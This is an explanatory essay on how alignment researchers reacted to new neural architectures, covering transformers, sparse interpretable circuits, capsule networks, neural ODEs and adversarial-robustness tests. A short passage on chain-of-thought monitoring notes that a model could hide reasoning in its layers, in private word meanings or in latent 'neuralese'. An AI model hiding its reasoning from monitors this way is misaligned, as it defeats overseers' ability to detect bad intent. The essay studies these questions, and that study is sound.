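# How AI alignment researchers have reacted to new neural network architectures

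## Why would a new architecture matter for AI safety?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through many simple, connected units. Its architecture is the fixed plan for what the units compute and how they connect. Engineers choose the architecture, and training then sets the weights, the adjustable numbers (billions in a large language model) that control how strongly one unit affects the next.

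Occasionally a research group announces a new neural network architecture with striking results, and someone says that it will make AI safer or more dangerous. This happened in 2017 with capsule networks (a design for recognising images), in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (a small network that solves puzzles), and with several others in between. Each time, AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, have had to decide how seriously to take the news.

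A new architecture may change the mechanisms that form inside an AI model, or make them easier or harder to see. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares building an AI system to growing a plant. Developers choose an architecture, a broad type of data and a training algorithm, but nobody designs the mechanisms that emerge from them. Amodei traces many worries about AI to the resulting opacity, since people can't rule out harmful behaviour in a system they don't understand.

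### Four standard designs

The multilayer perceptron is the oldest of the common designs. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the total through a simple curve called an activation function. The design has no built-in assumptions about order or space, but nearly all other designs use it as a component.

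A convolutional network suits images because it slides the same small filter across the whole picture, so a filter that learns to detect edges in one corner detects them everywhere. Later layers combine edges into textures and textures into objects.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time, updating a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as memory. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with extra parts that control what the memory keeps, and it was a leading choice for language before 2017. It is slow because it must finish processing each word before it can start on the next.

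*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence and convolution with attention, a way for each position in a sequence to draw information from others. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each position, each of them a vector (a list of numbers). To update a position, the network scores its query against the key of each position it may draw from, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values using those weights. A small multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. Information can pass between any two words in one step, and during training the network can process all the words at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, a problem that motivates many proposed successors to the transformer.

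### What the architecture does not settle

Architecture alone does not determine what a network ends up doing. The training data, the training objective and the scale also matter. The objective is the score that training pushes the network to improve, which for a language model is usually how well it predicts the next fragment of text. Scale is the number of weights and the amount of data and computation. Headline results always come from a combination of such factors. For example, the record translation scores that Vaswani and colleagues reported came from a new architecture trained on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, with a particular procedure for adjusting the weights, for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

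Image recognition shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an architecture from the effects of other changes made alongside it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, found that transformers applied to images matched ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, with roughly two to four times less computation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that competed with leading vision transformers, using design choices most of which others had already tried individually. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks on a very large labelled image collection, using up to 110,000 core-hours of computation, and matched the reported accuracy of vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of computation. The transformers' 2020 advantage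 over the ResNets of the day was real, but it didn't show that convolution was the reason those ResNets needed more computation.

Progress in language models may owe more to better data than to better design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a representative model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. A recipe includes the optimiser and learning rate as well as the architecture, so the share due to architecture alone is smaller. But the earliest and latest recipes, GPT-2 and OLMo-2, are both transformers, so the experiment leaves out the move to transformers. Patel and Han also suspect that the main value of better recipes was to make much larger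 training runs possible, which an experiment on small models would not show.

### How a design could make AI safer or more dangerous

A new architecture could be harder to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Distribution shift is an unintended difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Both matter for safety because a system that behaves well in testing may behave differently when it faces an attacker or an unfamiliar situation.

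Vision transformers had a reputation for resisting both adversarial attacks and distribution shift. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier comparisons had used a transformer of about 86 million weights and a convolutional network of about 25 million, and had trained them differently. They matched the two for size and for accuracy on ordinary images, and trained both to withstand attack. Under a standard attack, the transformer still classified more images correctly, 40.32% against 32.26%. But when they replaced the convolutional network's activation function with the one that transformers use, its score rose to 40.27%. An activation function is a small, interchangeable part of the architecture and is separate from attention, so attention did not explain the transformer's lead. The transformer also did better under distribution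 shift. On a set of difficult natural photographs, with objects half hidden or in fog, it scored 12.2%, while the convolutional network reached only 6.3% with the best training recipe they could find. Training the convolutional network to imitate the transformer did not close the gap either. They concluded that this advantage came from the attention-based design.

A new architecture could also be easier to interpret. Interpretability is the study of what a network computes inside, which is hard in ordinary networks partly because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. In the sparsest case, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks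 in Python code, they removed everything the model did not need. The remaining circuits, meaning the units and connections that do the task, were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

The circuits were also small enough that researchers could use them to predict the model's behavior. One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Longer lists also misled ordinary transformers of similar ability. However, for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits clearer but the model's own predictions less accurate.

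Interpretability might instead improve with capability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of the interpretability pioneer's beliefs, reports his observation that stronger networks tend to have crisper concepts. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. On this view, researchers don't need to weaken a network to understand it, at least until models pass human level, when Olah expected their concepts to become alien.

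A network's architecture can also determine whether its reasoning appears as text. Many language models write out a chain of thought as they work towards an answer, and a person or a second program can read it for signs of bad intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why the transformer makes this useful. While a transformer produces one word, information inside it flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only through text that the model writes and then reads. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

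Korbak and colleagues caution that this is a limited guarantee, because short reasoning can stay hidden in the layers and a model might come to use words in a private sense. Still, the bottleneck comes from the architecture, so a different architecture can remove it. A model that uses latent reasoning, often called neuralese, carries its reasoning from step to step as vectors of numbers and might never need to put a thought into words. Of the ways an architecture could affect safety, this one most directly removes a safeguard that people already use.

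Finally, a better architecture could speed AI up. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and a jump in efficiency leaves less time for all safety work. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the clearest case. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at a range of small sizes and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same quality of prediction. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of about 350. That figure depends heavily on a fitted curve, and Gundlach and colleagues call their experiments relatively small (no model had more than 29 million weights). But the transformer's advantage clearly grew with scale, so a small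 experiment could make an architecture that is much better at scale look only modestly better, or even worse.

### Ablation, replication and adoption

To find out which part of a system is responsible for its performance, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part and measure what changes. Vaswani and colleagues did this for the transformer. Cutting its eight parallel attention units per layer to one lowered translation quality by 0.9 points on BLEU, the usual scale, while replacing the fixed signals that mark word order with learned ones made almost no difference. Multiplying the gains from separate changes doesn't reliably give their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues did so, they got a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once gave 7.9.

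A replication is an independent test of whether a reported result holds. A design is adopted when leading or widely deployed models use all or part of it. Partial use counts because hybrid models mix attention layers with layers of another kind, so a design can become part of the models people use without replacing the transformer.

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another, as weight-sparse transformers have. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, retrained such models and mostly confirmed the main finding, with smaller circuits on two of three language tasks and mixed results on the third. But the extracted circuits often didn't show what the full model does. The extraction method could find a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with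 "when". On a kind of sentence left out of the extraction, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, while many extracted circuits were almost always wrong. Drori attributes this to the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Later work is more encouraging about the sparse models themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their remaining weights make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models. As for adoption, Gao and colleagues wrote in the original paper that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" because they are so inefficient to train and run.

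### Belief and evidence

Forecasters use the word "updating" for changing how strongly one believes something when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule is the formula for doing this, and it combines a starting point, the base rate, with a likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen. For a new architecture, that might be the share of earlier, similarly praised designs that leading developers went on to adopt. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If designs that fail produce spectacular benchmark scores nearly as often as designs that succeed, the ratio is close to one, and such a score should barely change anyone's belief, even if it feels like strong evidence.

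Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them occur. Checking calibration takes many numerical forecasts, so a remark that some design "could be huge for safety" can't be checked this way.

### Who is reacting

Accounts of how "the alignment community" received a design usually mix three groups. Professional alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits; the paper by Korbak and colleagues had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Participants in forums such as LessWrong, where AI risk is a constant subject, range from these professionals to students and anonymous hobbyists. The network's designers know it best and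 have the most reason to praise it, and safety may be an afterthought for them. Vaswani and colleagues gave one short paragraph to the "side benefit" that attention might make models more interpretable.

Keeping these groups apart matters because the same statement is stronger evidence from some of them than from others. A designer's claim that a network is interpretable is a hypothesis the designer would like to be true. An anonymous comment may be shrewd, but it isn't evidence of what professionals believed. Some people belong to more than one group. Leo Gao was both a designer and an alignment researcher when he announced the weight-sparse results in a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. The same day, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked how the method would scale to circuits for something like a model's goals and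 principles, which presumably involve far more than a handful of units. The question is good and Kokotajlo is well placed to ask it, but it shows only one person's reaction.

Forum threads are a small, self-selected sample of opinion, and nobody knows for sure who reads LessWrong. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* calls the site's voluntary census "our best view" of its users, yet the number of replies fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020, then rose to 558 in 2023. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, attributed the peaks and troughs in the 2023 replies to an experiment with where the survey was advertised. Alignment researchers also misjudge each other's views. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which polled them separately from the wider effective altruism movement, found that they thought alignment work unlikely to speed up AI capabilities much,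 but expected their colleagues to rate that danger higher. Researchers who found an announcement unimportant had little reason to post about it, so the threads probably overstate how much researchers cared.

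## Were capsule networks harder to fool than ordinary image classifiers?

Capsule networks are image classifiers whose basic unit outputs a vector instead of a single number. Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google Brain presented the best-known version in 2017. In 2018 they published evidence that capsules resist adversarial attacks much better than a convolutional network. Other researchers later found that the advantage depended heavily on the attack, and an attack designed for capsules removed most of it in some tests.

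### How a capsule network works

Convolutional networks often use max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small area of the image and discards its exact position. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton tried to keep that information by using capsules, which are groups of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a certain object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt.

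A probability can't exceed one, so the network applies a squashing function to each capsule. If s is the capsule's total input and |s| is the length of s, the output v is:

v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) × (s / |s|)

The first factor sets the new length and the second keeps the direction. An input of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, and one of length 10 shrinks to about 0.99.

Each capsule then predicts the output of every capsule in the layer above. Capsule i multiplies its own output uᵢ by a matrix of learned weights Wᵢⱼ, which gives a prediction vector ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ for capsule j. These predictions are also known as votes. The matrix can encode a fixed spatial relationship, such as where a digit must be if its loop is here. A loop called routing by agreement settles how much each vote counts:

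1. Each lower capsule i divides its influence among the higher capsules in shares cᵢⱼ that sum to one. The shares come from scores bᵢⱼ by the formula cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). All the scores start at zero, so the shares start equal.
2. Each higher capsule j adds up its votes, weighted by the shares, to get sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ. Squashing sⱼ gives its output vⱼ.
3. The network adds the scalar product ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ to the score bᵢⱼ. This product is large when the vote and the output are long and point the same way, so votes that agree with the result gain influence.

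Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds. Training fixes the matrices, but the network works out the shares afresh for every image.

Suppose one lower capsule has detected a loop and another has detected a straight stroke below it. Each votes on two higher capsules, one for the digit 9 and one for the digit 6. The loop and the stroke imply the same position for a 9, so both vote (1, 0). A 6 with its loop there would sit too high, and a 6 with its stroke there would sit too low, so their votes for the 6 are (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the first round, each lower capsule gives half its influence to each digit. The votes for the 9 add up to (1, 0), which squashes to a length of 0.5, and the votes for the 6 cancel out. The 9's share then rises to 62% in the second round and 75% in the third, which increases its length to 0.61 and then 0.69, while the 6's length stays at zero.

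In the full network, 1,152 small capsules vote for ten digit capsules. During training, an extra network redraws the image from the correct digit's capsule, which pushes that capsule to record details such as stroke thickness.

Capsule networks did well on simple images in early tests. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many weights. They also trained both kinds of network on digits they had shifted but not otherwise changed, then tested them on digits with small rotations and distortions. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues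 thought capsules would probably need "a lot more small insights" before they could beat a highly developed technology.

### The claims about robustness

Unlike an ordinary unit, which responds to how well its input matches its stored weights, a capsule responds to the agreement among several predictions. One might hope that a small change to the pixels would rarely push many predictions in the same wrong direction.

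In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018), Hinton, Sabour and Frosst tested whether a revised capsule network was harder to fool. The network represents a part's position and orientation as a four-by-four matrix, and a separate number gives the probability that the part is present. It routes votes with expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for finding clusters. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles, its error rate was 1.4%, against a previous best of 2.56%.

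The researchers attacked the capsule network with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to find whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. The capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%, the rate expected from guessing among the five kinds of toy, while the convolutional network's accuracy dropped well below that. The capsule network also did much better against a version of the attack that takes several smaller steps.

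Both of these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network and can compute its gradient. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, but can query the network and observe its answers, or build adversarial examples for a different network and try them on the target. Hinton and colleagues tried the second method, using images built to fool a convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better on them than another convolutional network did. The paper's abstract mentions only the white-box result.

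The same three researchers then proposed a way to detect attacks using the extra network that redraws the image (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018, *DARCCC*). If an attacker makes a capsule network classify a picture of a 6 as a 1, the picture redrawn from the "1" capsule tends to look like a 1, and so differs from the input. Their detector flags an image when this difference exceeds a threshold, which they set so that it would flag 5% of genuine images. The method also worked on convolutional networks, but the capsule network detected attacks more accurately on all three datasets.

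Frosst and colleagues also tested their detector against an attack designed to change the classification while keeping the redrawn image close to the input. It evaded detection but succeeded less often. Many of the images it produced resembled the wrong class, and an image that looks like a 0 to a person is hardly an adversarial example if the network classifies it as a 0. They doubted that the detector would work unchanged on richer photographs, where two images with similar content can differ greatly pixel by pixel. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues developed the method further and again found that attacks designed to evade it succeeded much less often.

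### Why the white-box result was suspicious

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the network, can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a network that truly resists white-box attacks should also resist black-box ones. When a defence works only against white-box attacks, a likely explanation is gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them, so an attack that follows it fails to find them. An attacker can avoid this problem by using the gradients of a different network.

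*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness, all accepted at ICLR 2018, the machine-learning conference that also published the paper by Hinton and colleagues. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

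One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, a step with no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack. A black-box attack had reduced accuracy to 67%, which should be impossible if the white-box attack worked properly. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves by itself.

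Capsule networks were not among the nine, and the evidence that they masked their gradients was weaker. Hinton and colleagues reported that capsules lost their advantage over a convolutional network under black-box attack, but they did not report that black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones. They had also checked for the crudest kind of masking, in which the gradient is zero or vanishingly small. The capsule network had fewer zeros in its gradient than the convolutional network, and its gradients were about a hundred times smaller, whereas others had found gradients 10¹⁶ times smaller in an earlier failed defence. But a gradient of reasonable size can still point in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues traced one kind of masking to defences that run a computation repeatedly and feed each result into the next, as routing does. Neural ODEs were later suspected of masking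 too.

The public record of alignment researchers' reactions is too thin to describe them as either excited or sceptical about capsules. The design's inventors made the robustness claims, and the people who tested them mostly worked on machine learning or computer security. At least one outside reader immediately noticed the weak point, which gave anyone who read past the paper's abstract a reason for caution from the start. In a blog post named after the paper, *Matrix capsules with EM routing* (2017), this reader called the black-box result "a shame", since real attackers are more likely to lack access to the network.

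### Later tests

In *CapsAttacks* (2019), Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues attacked classifiers of German traffic signs using only the probabilities that the networks output. Their method changes pixels in busy parts of the image, where people are least likely to notice. The capsule network was harder to fool than a five-layer convolutional network and slightly easier to fool than a nine-layer one. On a 120 km/h sign, the attack fooled the capsule network before the changes exceeded the visibility limit, but fooled the nine-layer network only after they had exceeded it. The capsule network's original answer had a probability of only 0.037, compared with 0.976 for the nine-layer network, so a small change was enough to fool it. However, the researchers ran the attack on only two images, which is far too few to rank the designs.

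Michels, Uelwer and colleagues made a broader comparison in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They trained capsule and convolutional networks to nearly equal accuracy on four datasets, then measured how much each of four attacks had to change an image to fool them. The table gives the average change, with the convolutional network first and the capsule network second. A larger number means the network was harder to fool.

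| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.40 / 1.82 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 1.38 / 0.72 |
| DeepFool | 1.07 / 2.02 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.16 |
| Universal | 6.71 / 11.45 | 2.61 / 5.31 | 2.46 / 8.59 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The capsule networks were sturdier in nine of the sixteen comparisons. They won all four on MNIST but only one of four on CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset. (Michels and colleagues had to use a different capsule design for CIFAR-10, so the trend may not be due to the images alone.)

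The boundary attack is especially informative because it doesn't use the gradient, so gradient masking can't stop it. It starts with a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong, then takes random steps towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. On three of the four datasets, it needed smaller changes to fool the capsule network. The universal attack, which looks for a single change that works on many images, relies on the fast gradient sign method, and capsule networks looked more robust to it on all four datasets. Gradient masking would produce roughly this pattern. But capsule networks were also usually a little easier to fool with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients too, so any masking was partial. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsules "can be fooled as easily as convolutional neural networks". Their results support the weaker claim that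 capsules had no general advantage.

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that the routing loop was obscuring the gradient, so they left it out when calculating how to change the image. Their attack averages the votes, squashes the average and follows the gradient of the result. They then tested the altered image on the full capsule network, including routing.

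The experiments compared a standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, with a capsule network that used ResNet-18 to process the image before voting. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images the two were about equally accurate, at 92.2% and 92.8%. Under a strong standard attack that takes many small gradient steps, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to zero and the capsule network's to 17.3%. The vote attack, which leaves routing out of the calculation, cut the capsule network's accuracy to 4.8%. On SVHN, the standard attack reduced ResNet-18 to 0.06% and the capsule network to 34.8%, and the vote attack reduced the capsule network to 8.1%. Both attacks targeted the same capsule network, so the vote attack's greater success is good evidence that routing had been obscuring which changes to an image would fool it.

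The capsule networks still had a small lead, but Gu and colleagues declined to call them more robust, because they had more weights than the convolutional networks and a better attack might lower their scores further. Training on adversarial examples gave far more protection than capsules did, and it left capsules with no clear advantage. After this training, the capsule network scored 44.1% on CIFAR-10 under the vote attack, and ResNet-18 scored 43.9% under the standard one. On SVHN, the capsule network scored 34.9% and ResNet-18 scored 36.1%.

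The vote attack also weakened the detector. On Fashion-MNIST, a standard attack adapted to evade detection fooled the capsule network without being detected on 78.2% of images, and adding the vote attack raised this to 86.1%. The rate for a convolutional network with the same kind of detector was 81.2%. Some of the undetected images had visibly turned into another class, so these rates overstate how often the detector failed, but they give little reason to think that capsules improved detection.

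### Which parts of the design helped?

The original papers compared whole capsule networks with whole convolutional networks, so they could not show whether routing by agreement caused the gains. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Hu removed or replaced five parts of the design in turn: the voting matrices, the routing loop, the squashing function, the training objective and the network that redraws the image. They tested distorted digits, overlapping digits and how neatly a capsule's numbers correspond to properties such as rotation. Despite the broad title, they did not test adversarial examples, on which they thought it difficult to reach a solid conclusion.

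On the distorted digits, the original capsule network had scored 79%, and the convolutional network it was compared with in 2017 had scored 66%. Removing the routing loop raised the capsule network's score to about 82%, but a simple convolutional network with fewer than half as many weights scored 94%. This network differed from the 2017 convolutional network mainly in using larger filters and in averaging each feature over the whole image, a common step. The weak comparison had made capsules look better than they were, much as a mismatched activation function had done for vision transformers.

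Routing did help with overlapping digits, raising accuracy from about 90% to 93% in one version of the network. A convolutional network with large filters still did better on this task than the capsule network, at 97.1% against 95.2%. Redrawing the image and squashing both made the internal numbers correspond more closely to visible properties, but routing weakened that correspondence. The two helpful parts also work in convolutional networks. No single convolutional network beat capsules on every test, but Gu and colleagues found that routing, the most distinctive part of the design, often did harm. That weakens the case for capsules more than one successful attack would.

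### Why capsules did not scale

Hinton and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with a plan to test much larger capsule networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that was then the main test for image classifiers. Routing made this difficult because it repeats its calculations for every image, and in the 2017 design every capsule in one layer votes for every capsule in the next. *DeepCaps* (2019) compares stacking such layers to stacking the fully connected layers of a multilayer perceptron, and proposes routing blocks of capsules together to reduce the number of weights. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) says that capsules had not been applied to tasks as large as ImageNet because routing took too much computation.

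Sabour and colleagues also noted a drawback of the idea itself, which is that a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in an image, including the clutter. The backgrounds in CIFAR-10 were already too varied for a network of reasonable size to model, a problem that doesn't show up with handwritten digits on a black background.

Existing hardware and software made matters worse. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) argues that specialised chips encourage engineers to optimise a few large, inflexible routines, and that programming tools then develop around those routines. A 2019 summary of the paper, published under the same title, explains that researchers who step outside the mainstream find it so hard to get acceptable speed that many are discouraged from trying. Gu, Wu and Tresp encountered this speed problem with capsules. Even without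 routing, their attack took about 415 milliseconds per image, compared with 325 for the same kind of attack on ResNet-18. They attributed the difference to software that handles convolution very efficiently and voting less so.

A design can therefore fail to spread for reasons unrelated to its merits, so the fate of capsules doesn't prove the idea was bad. But better software would have made routing faster without making it more useful, and routing often wasn't useful in the tests by Gu, Tresp and Hu. The vision transformer, which appeared in 2020 as a serious rival to convolutional networks, used attention layers that suited existing hardware much better. Hinton and colleagues had compared routing to attention running in the opposite direction, because the higher capsules compete for each lower capsule's vote.

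The survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) shows that research on capsules continued, much of it on new routing methods. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018) raised further doubts about the old methods. It measured whether routing changed with the class of the image, and found that neither method from Hinton's group adapted in the way the paper's own robust design required. It proposed a replacement that did. The review *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks* (2022) reports that another method, self-routing, is more accurate and harder to attack than expectation-maximisation routing.

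These newer versions might be harder to fool than older capsule networks, but that is a low standard. Gu, Wu and Tresp tested their vote attack on the 2017 routing method and left other versions for later, noting that the attack would need adapting to each. More recent theory doesn't settle the matter either. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) gives an objective that the 2017 loop minimises and a proof that the loop converges. This answers a complaint that Hinton and colleagues had made about the original design, but the loop can still converge on the wrong answer if an attacker has corrupted the votes.

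## Were neural ODEs more robust because they are continuous?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a network whose hidden state changes continuously over time instead of passing through a fixed number of layers. Four researchers at the University of Toronto introduced the design in 2018, and their paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did not claim that it would resist adversarial attacks, but a group in Singapore did in 2019 and attributed the resistance to continuity. In 2020 another group found that the robustness of its own neural ODEs came mostly from gradient masking, which had also made capsule networks look more robust than they were.

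### From layers to a differential equation

Each layer of a residual network, or ResNet, computes a change and adds it to the hidden state. If hₜ is the state at layer t and θₜ is that layer's weights, then:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, θₜ)

This has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. Euler's method multiplies the current rate of change by a short time step, adds the result to the current value, and repeats. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, considered what happens as the layers become more numerous and the steps smaller. In the limit, the network becomes a differential equation:

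dh/dt = f(h, t, θ)

Here f is a small neural network that gives the rate of change of the state. The input is the state at time 0, the output is the state at a later time T, and a numerical solver computes the output from the input.

Suppose the state is a single number, f(h) = −2h, T is 1 and the input is 1. One Euler step of length 1 gives 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. Four steps of length 0.25 each halve the state, giving 0.0625. Ten steps of 0.1 give about 0.107, and the exact solution is e⁻², or about 0.135. The single step is a residual layer and the exact solution is a neural ODE, so the two can give answers with opposite signs even when they use the same f. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) shows that adding layers may not close the gap between a ResNet and a neural ODE unless the layers vary smoothly from one to the next.

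Training requires the gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The usual method stores every intermediate state, which takes a lot of memory when a solver makes hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It tracks a(t), the effect on the loss L of a small change to the state at time t:

a(t) = ∂L/∂h(t), and da/dt = −a × ∂f/∂h

The solver starts at the output and runs backwards in time, adding up the gradient for the weights. It recomputes the states instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. In the example, ∂f/∂h is −2, so a(0) is 0.135 times a(1). Changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by only about 0.00135.

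On MNIST, the neural ODE had an error rate of 0.42% with 220,000 weights, and a ResNet had 0.41% with 600,000. *Replacing Neural Networks with Black-Box ODE Solvers*, an early slide presentation by the same team, listed expected benefits including fewer weights, constant memory and an adjustable balance between speed and accuracy, but it did not list resistance to attack.

### Trajectories that cannot cross

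A trajectory is the path the state takes from input to output. As long as f doesn't change too abruptly, the trajectories of two different inputs can never reach the same state at the same time.

*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) argued that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust because their trajectories can't cross. In the paper's example, the state is a single number and one trajectory runs between two neighbours. If an attacker changes the input slightly and the trajectory still starts between those neighbours, it must also finish between them. The output therefore can't move further than the distance between the neighbours' outputs, a bound that convolutional networks lack.

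But neighbouring trajectories may finish far apart. If f(h) = 2h, trajectories never cross, but the distance between them is 7.4 times as large by time 1, and if f(h) = 5h it is 148 times as large. Yan and colleagues acknowledged that the distance can grow exponentially with how steeply f changes with the state, and that this steepness is hard to limit directly. Two neighbours also can't enclose a third trajectory when the state has thousands of dimensions, because it can go around them.

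The same property limits what a neural ODE can represent. In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) gave the example of a function, such as f(x) = −x, that sends 1 to −1 and −1 to 1. The two trajectories would have to cross, so no neural ODE with a one-number state can compute it. When they trained one to try, it sent every input to zero. A ResNet can compute such a function because its steps are jumps. The single Euler step in the example above computes f(x) = −x.

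Dupont and colleagues considered a two-dimensional problem in which a disc of points from one class sits inside a ring of points from another. A straight line can separate the classes only if the disc first passes through the ring. A neural ODE can approximate this by squeezing the disc through gaps between the training points, but the solver then needs many more steps and the network does worse on new points. To fix this, they appended zeros to the input, giving the trajectories extra dimensions in which to avoid one another. With the same number of weights, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.7% to 60.6%. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) points out that extra dimensions aren't always necessary. If f changes with time, two trajectories in the plane can pass through the same place at different times, which is enough to solve the ring problem.

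### The robustness experiments

Yan and colleagues compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks that had about as many weights. They used MNIST, SVHN and ImgNet10, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet categories, and tested each network only on altered versions of images it had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage still classified correctly, with the convolutional network first and the neural ODE second. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes many small gradient steps.

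| Dataset | Heavy random noise | Fast gradient sign attack | PGD, after training on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.4 / 73.2 | 24.0 / 42.1 | 32.9 / 64.7 |
| SVHN | 60.9 / 78.2 | 13.7 / 43.0 | 14.0 / 27.2 |
| ImgNet10 | 40.8 / 48.7 | 18.1 / 27.2 | 11.2 / 12.3 |

Gradient masking can't explain the results for random noise, because noise doesn't use the gradient, so the neural ODEs did tolerate noise better in these tests. But on ImgNet10, the most realistic dataset, the advantage nearly disappeared once both networks had trained on noisy images. Both then scored 92.6% on noise, and the neural ODE led by one to two points under attack.

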